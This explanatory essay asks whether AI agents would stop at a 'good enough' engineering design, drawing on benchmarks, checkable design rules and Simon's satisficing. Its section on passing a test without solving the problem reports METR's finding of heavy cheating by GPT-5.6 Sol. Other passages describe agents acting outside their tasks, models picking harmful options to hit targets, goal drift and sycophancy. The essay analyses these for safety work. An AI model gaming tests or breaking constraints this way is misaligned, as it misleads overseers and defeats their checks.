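Engineers stop at a good enough design for three main reasons. Searching further takes time and money, a code or client has already specified how much is enough, and engineers learn from their profession what a reasonable design looks like. Whether an AI system would also stop there depends on which of these reasons apply to it.

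Most of the evidence comes from large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train these models to follow instructions and complete tasks, and build agents by letting the models run software and act on the results.

### Is search still costly?

Simon conceded that nobody would satisfice if they could optimise equally well, so designers who stop at good enough because further search takes too much effort will continue once it becomes easy. Cheaper computing has already led engineers to design steel beams with less spare capacity.

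Language models are still poor at searching on their own. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) compared them with classical search algorithms on standard mathematical functions, allowing each method 1,608 tries. The language models did substantially worse, and their results generally declined as the number of variables rose. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gave models problems with two and five variables and told them only the limits of the search and the results of their earlier proposals. The models often moved greedily in one direction, and either settled quickly or committed to a poor one. The engineers Ullman and colleagues recorded also stuck with early ideas.

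This weakness doesn't offer much protection, because an agent can run a classical optimiser just as an engineer can. Models also do better when they get feedback. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 101 design tasks in nine fields, including control systems, structures and computer chips. Many different designs could pass each task, and simulations or other programs checked whether a design met the requirements. The best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time. On a subset of 71 tasks, the researchers showed models their test results and asked for a better design. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%. Every model failed all the analogue circuit tasks, even after ten rounds.

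These models fell short of good enough, so their results are little evidence of whether they would stop there. Guo and colleagues classified the errors of three models and found that between 55% and 67% were gaps in engineering knowledge or violations of stated constraints.

Recent agents meet requirements more often, and they do so quickly. In *RAC*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on circuit board layout. With the best method, the average attempt took 9 to 89 seconds, depending on the model. At nine seconds each, an agent could make 3,200 attempts in an eight-hour day. At that speed, the engineer willing to search for pumps for a day would raise her standard from about 74.7% to about 76.8%.

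People still need time to review the results. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software-writing agents and surveyed another 80. As code became easier to produce, deciding what to build, reviewing the code and evaluating the agents became a larger share of the work. An engineer with little time for review may therefore look at only a few designs. But her agent can search thousands and show her the one with the highest score, so the optimiser's curse still applies.

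### Rules that software can check

Design codes apply whatever the designer's motives, so people can choose to apply them to AI work. US states generally require a licensed engineer to take responsibility for the plans of large buildings, whether a colleague or a program drew them. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence restrains the engineer and her firm but not the program, so it helps only if it makes them check the program's work.

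Zheng and colleagues studied how to divide work between an agent and engineering software. Their 98 circuit-board tasks each had a list of constraints. For example, copper tracks had to keep a minimum distance from each other, and a certain capacitor might have to sit next to the chip it served. A board passed only if it met every constraint. The table gives the average pass rate of the nine models for each division of work:

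| What the agent decides | Boards that passed |
|---|---|
| Exact positions of parts and tracks | 23.2% |
| The same, with a programming tool for the arithmetic | 21.0% |
| Which of several software-generated layouts to use | 37.4% |
| Relations between parts, one at a time | 62.4% |
| Only the general requirements | 74.0% |
| All the relations between parts, together | 90.9% |

Zheng and colleagues call the last method a relational agent contract (RAC). The agent might request that a capacitor be "close" to a chip, and layout software works out the coordinates. Separate programs then check the board without relying on the layout software's assessment. If a check fails, the agent receives feedback on which one and can change its request, within a limit of five calls to the model.

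The method affected the pass rate more than the choice of model did. With the relational method, eight of the nine models passed between 89.8% and 95.9% of the tasks, while no model passed more than 80.6% with any other method. Claude Opus 5 passed only two fewer of the 98 tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.8.

The same researchers gave the models 30 standard factory-scheduling problems. Each job had to go through its steps in order, and no machine could do two jobs at once. A schedule passed as good enough if it was valid and took at most 25% longer than the shortest possible one. Models that directly stated job priorities and relations passed 96.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% for models that had to write a program to do it.

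This is a satisficing standard, but the experiment couldn't show whether the agents would satisfice. The researchers didn't tell the agents the optimum, so the agents couldn't know when they had passed. Every agent also had to submit three schedules, and only the last counted. One model, Kimi-K2.7, passed all 30 problems with its first schedule and 29 with its last, so on one problem it would have done better to stop after the first. The circuit-board agents could finish early, but we can't tell from the pass rates whether they did so because the board was good enough.

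Zheng and colleagues point out that their approach works only where suitable engineering software and an independent checker exist or can be built. It also leaves out requirements that can't be written as checks, such as loosely stated preferences.

Outside checks are also useful when no design meets the requirements. In *Harness as an Asset*, Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on an engineering task with contradictory requirements. The model gave the right answer 90% of the time when the instructions included a hint to check for a paradox, and never without the hint. Zhang attributes such failures partly to training that rewards complete answers, which makes a model produce a design instead of reporting that none exists.

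Zhang proposes writing engineering rules in a form that software can check, and locking them. Suppose rain limits a self-driving car's vision to 30 metres and the car needs 80 metres to stop. The software rejects the design and reports which limit the design broke, and the agent tries again or refers the conflict to people. Neither the agent nor an ordinary user can relax the rule, because any change needs formal approval. NASA had no such lock on its engine rules when it changed the definition of a failed turbine blade.

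Before using a rule, engineers test it on designs they know to be good and bad. Zhang warns that if a flawed rule passes these tests, the system will reliably produce designs with that flaw. His evidence comes from simulated tasks in automated driving and drug manufacture, so it gives little indication of how well the approach would work in a real design office.

### Passing a test without solving the problem

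A pass-or-fail goal removes the reward for going beyond the standard, but an agent can still pass by exploiting a weakness in the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

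METR detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or exploits a loophole as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed data on several of the longest tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, so the post is less likely to exaggerate the cheating.

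Satisficing limits how high a score an agent aims for, but not the methods it uses to reach that score. If cheating is the easiest way to meet a standard, a satisficer has no more reason than a maximiser to refuse, unless the standard includes a rule against cheating.

Harder tasks can increase the share of training that reinforces cheating. Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcing whatever it did in attempts that passed a test. In 1,000 attempts at an easy task, 400 pass honestly and 5 pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, so about 1% of the reinforcement goes to cheating. On a much harder task, only 5 attempts pass honestly. If the flaw is just as easy to find, 5 attempts still pass by exploiting it, and half of the reinforcement goes to cheating. The developer would have to improve the test as the tasks got harder to keep that share from growing.

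Human engineers game tests too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. The cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents acted outside their assigned tasks.

Independent checks make cheating harder, but people have to keep improving them. Lyu and colleagues found that development teams sometimes rely on a test to judge an agent's work simply because the test exists. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which a model could pass an automated check of proofs about software without proving anything useful. A physical test is often harder to cheat, because a wing that survives 1.5 times its limit load is that strong, at least in the direction of the test load.

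### Do models learn engineers' habits?

On an optimistic view, models trained on human work inherit ordinary professional practice. Their training text includes textbooks, codes and design reports, in which engineers keep safety margins and stop once a design passes its checks. Such a model should propose a familiar beam with a normal safety factor, not an extreme design, without anyone having to program this restraint.

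Some evidence supports this view. Guo and colleagues found that models often fell back on memorised or textbook solutions without adapting them to the task, which accounted for between 10.5% and 18.8% of the errors they classified. A model that relies too much on textbook solutions is at least unlikely to invent a strange one. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models rated how harmful different choices were on a seven-point scale, and their ratings broadly agreed with people's.

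A more pessimistic view is that later training can override what a model learned from people. Developers increasingly reward models for results, such as code that passes its tests, and this reinforces whatever behavior produced those results. A habit such as leaving a margin will survive only if it helps the model pass, or at least doesn't get in the way.

Several experiments support part of this view. In *ManagerBench*, many of the models that recognised the harmful option chose it anyway to reach an operational goal. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models in situations where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help them meet a performance target. Some versions of each task demanded the result outright, while others only gave the agent a reason to pursue it. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%. Most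 models broke the rules at least a quarter of the time, and some later judged their own conduct unethical.

Knowing a professional norm is therefore not enough to make a model follow it. But the tests don't show that training for results caused the violations. People under pressure to meet targets break rules too, and NASA officials approved Challenger's launch although the seals had not met the original standard. A model could also have learned this behaviour from human writing. The model with no violations shows that some current systems can follow the rules in such tests, whatever the reason.

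A better experiment would give the same design tasks to a model before and after developers train it for results. Each task would have a clear pass mark, plenty of computing time and a known loophole. Researchers could count how often each version left a safety margin, used the loophole or kept searching after passing. If the optimists are right, the two versions should behave similarly.

Habits may also weaken during a single long task. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, had agents work towards a different goal before they were due to return to their assigned one. The longer they worked on the other goal, the more often they stated a goal that differed from the assigned one. Some interactions exceeded 140,000 tokens (words or parts of words). An engineer can also lose sight of a project's purpose while solving a sub-problem, but she usually has colleagues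 and a written brief to remind her.

### Can models hold a level?

Some engineering tasks require keeping a quantity near a target, as a thermostat does, rather than maximizing it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can do this over many steps. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through 10 trials of 100 steps for each task. At every step, the model received the current figures and a reward, then chose how much to add.

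Both models could usually hold one quantity at its target while random changes pushed it up or down. They had far more trouble with two quantities, even though the two were independent. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had let the second quantity rise 287 units above its target by step 28, and it kept adding more. Its additions grew from 10 units at step 29 to 325 at step 99, when the quantity was 10,984 units too high. The rewards had fallen as the quantity moved away from its target, so the model had the information it needed to stop.

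In another task, the model divided 10 units between two goods at each step, and each good became less valuable the more of it the model had. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial with a fairly even split, then put everything into the first good from step 11. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. A hint about the need for balance improved the results considerably, but some trials still failed.

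Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may simply add up a model's scores on its different aims. If the value of each of two goods is the square root of its amount, 500 units of each are worth √500 + √500 ≈ 44.7, while 1,000 units of one and none of the other are worth about 31.6. A simple sum of the amounts is 1,000 in both cases, so training on it would not favor the balanced split.

They also suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. This explanation fits the first trial well, because amounts of 15, 20 and 25 form a sequence that a text predictor would tend to continue. If so, the model wasn't trying to maximise anything. A pump would run faster and faster in either case, but clearing the record of past actions might stop the copying, while it wouldn't change an aim to maximise.

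The results show that models can fail on long tasks, but not how often, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples instead of total scores. Some trials succeeded throughout. Both models were small and are now old, and newer ones may do better. A thermostat would have done this job perfectly, so an engineer could leave the control to a simple device and let the model choose only the target.

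### Constraints instead of preferences

Developers often train a model with a single score that combines several aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that some aims should be constraints instead. They say a single score works when the aims are measurable and stable, share a common scale, and may legitimately be traded for each other. It fails for aims such as privacy, because a more helpful answer doesn't make up for revealing private data. Value-driven design has a similar limit, since a price works for an aircraft's weight but not for its wing strength.

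Suppose a developer scores the helpfulness of a model's answers from 0 to 10 and subtracts 5 for revealing someone's address. A discreet answer scores 4, and an indiscreet one with a helpfulness of 10 scores 5, so the scoring favors revealing the address. Raising the penalty to 20 solves this case, because no answer can gain more than 10 points. But it is often uncertain whether an answer reveals anything private. If the risk is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the scoring still favors the risky answer if it is 3 points more helpful. A constraint that the risk must stay below 1% rules that answer out, however helpful it is.

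Zhou and colleagues add that the situation determines which aims should be constraints, so a system has to work this out before it acts. They also want systems to treat asking for clarification, refusing and passing a decision to a person as ordinary choices. A model could then choose one of these when the requirements contradict each other, as in Zhang's test. Their proposal is conceptual and leaves open how reliably a model could recognise which constraints apply.

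*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which cites Simon, tested a simpler version of stopping at good enough. Its method steers a model's answers as they are produced, without retraining the model, to maximise one aim while keeping the others above set thresholds. On a collection of safety-related questions, it maximised helpfulness subject to a minimum score for harmlessness. GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated its answers at least as helpful as the alternative more often than those of the best rival method, by a margin of 22.3%, and the answers still met the harmlessness threshold.

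Maximising helpfulness subject to a harmlessness threshold is closer to minimising a beam's weight under a strength requirement than to satisficing in Simon's sense. Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents would avoid this maximisation. The harmlessness score is also a proxy, so a stronger search could find answers that pass the threshold and still do harm.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that any system built on optimisation turns every rule into a weight that a large enough gain can outweigh, so no rule is binding. One of its examples is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false statement because disagreeing would lower its expected reward.

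If this is right, it is a strong objection to relying on rules that exist only as part of a model's training. It is a weaker objection to checks outside the model. Circuit-board software rejects a layout with tracks too close together whether or not the agent tries to follow the rule. But such checks are reliable only if the agent can't change them or exploit flaws in them, which becomes harder to ensure as agents get better at finding those flaws.
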